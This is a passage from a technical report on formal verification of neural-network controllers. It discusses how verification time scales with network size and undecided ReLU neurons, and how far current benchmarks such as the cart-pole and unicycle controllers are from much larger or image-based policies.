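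Two further measurements would help explain the verification times. The average number of undecided neurons per cell would show whether larger networks behave in a more complicated way. Duplicating the neurons of a finished network, as described above, would show how much time the extra arithmetic adds on its own. If the duplicated network takes twice as long to verify but a retrained network of the same size takes 20 times as long, most of the added time comes from the function the retrained network has learned.

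### Beyond a thousand neurons

Sasaki and colleagues call the competition's networks "fairly simple". None has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs or nine outputs. The networks in this section's experiments are no larger. The largest FABRIC controller has 1,000 neurons in a single layer, and the largest certificate has 512.

These results provide little evidence about how the methods would handle a much larger policy. A controller with four inputs, two outputs and two layers of 1,024 neurons has about 1.06 million weights, 16 times as many as the docking controller. If the computation per cell grew in proportion, as it roughly did for the certificates of Vertovec and colleagues, bound propagation could still handle each cell. Nobody can tell from the existing data how many cells it would need. The difficulty may grow faster for methods that give each undecided ReLU unit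 a yes-or-no variable, because analysing ten control steps together could require more than 20,000 such variables.

A policy that reads camera images could have thousands of inputs, and a closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the image changes with the vehicle's position.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications for future benchmarks. More neurons alone might not make the suite much harder. Three tools each verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller in less than 11 seconds, while most tools still fail on the cart-pole.
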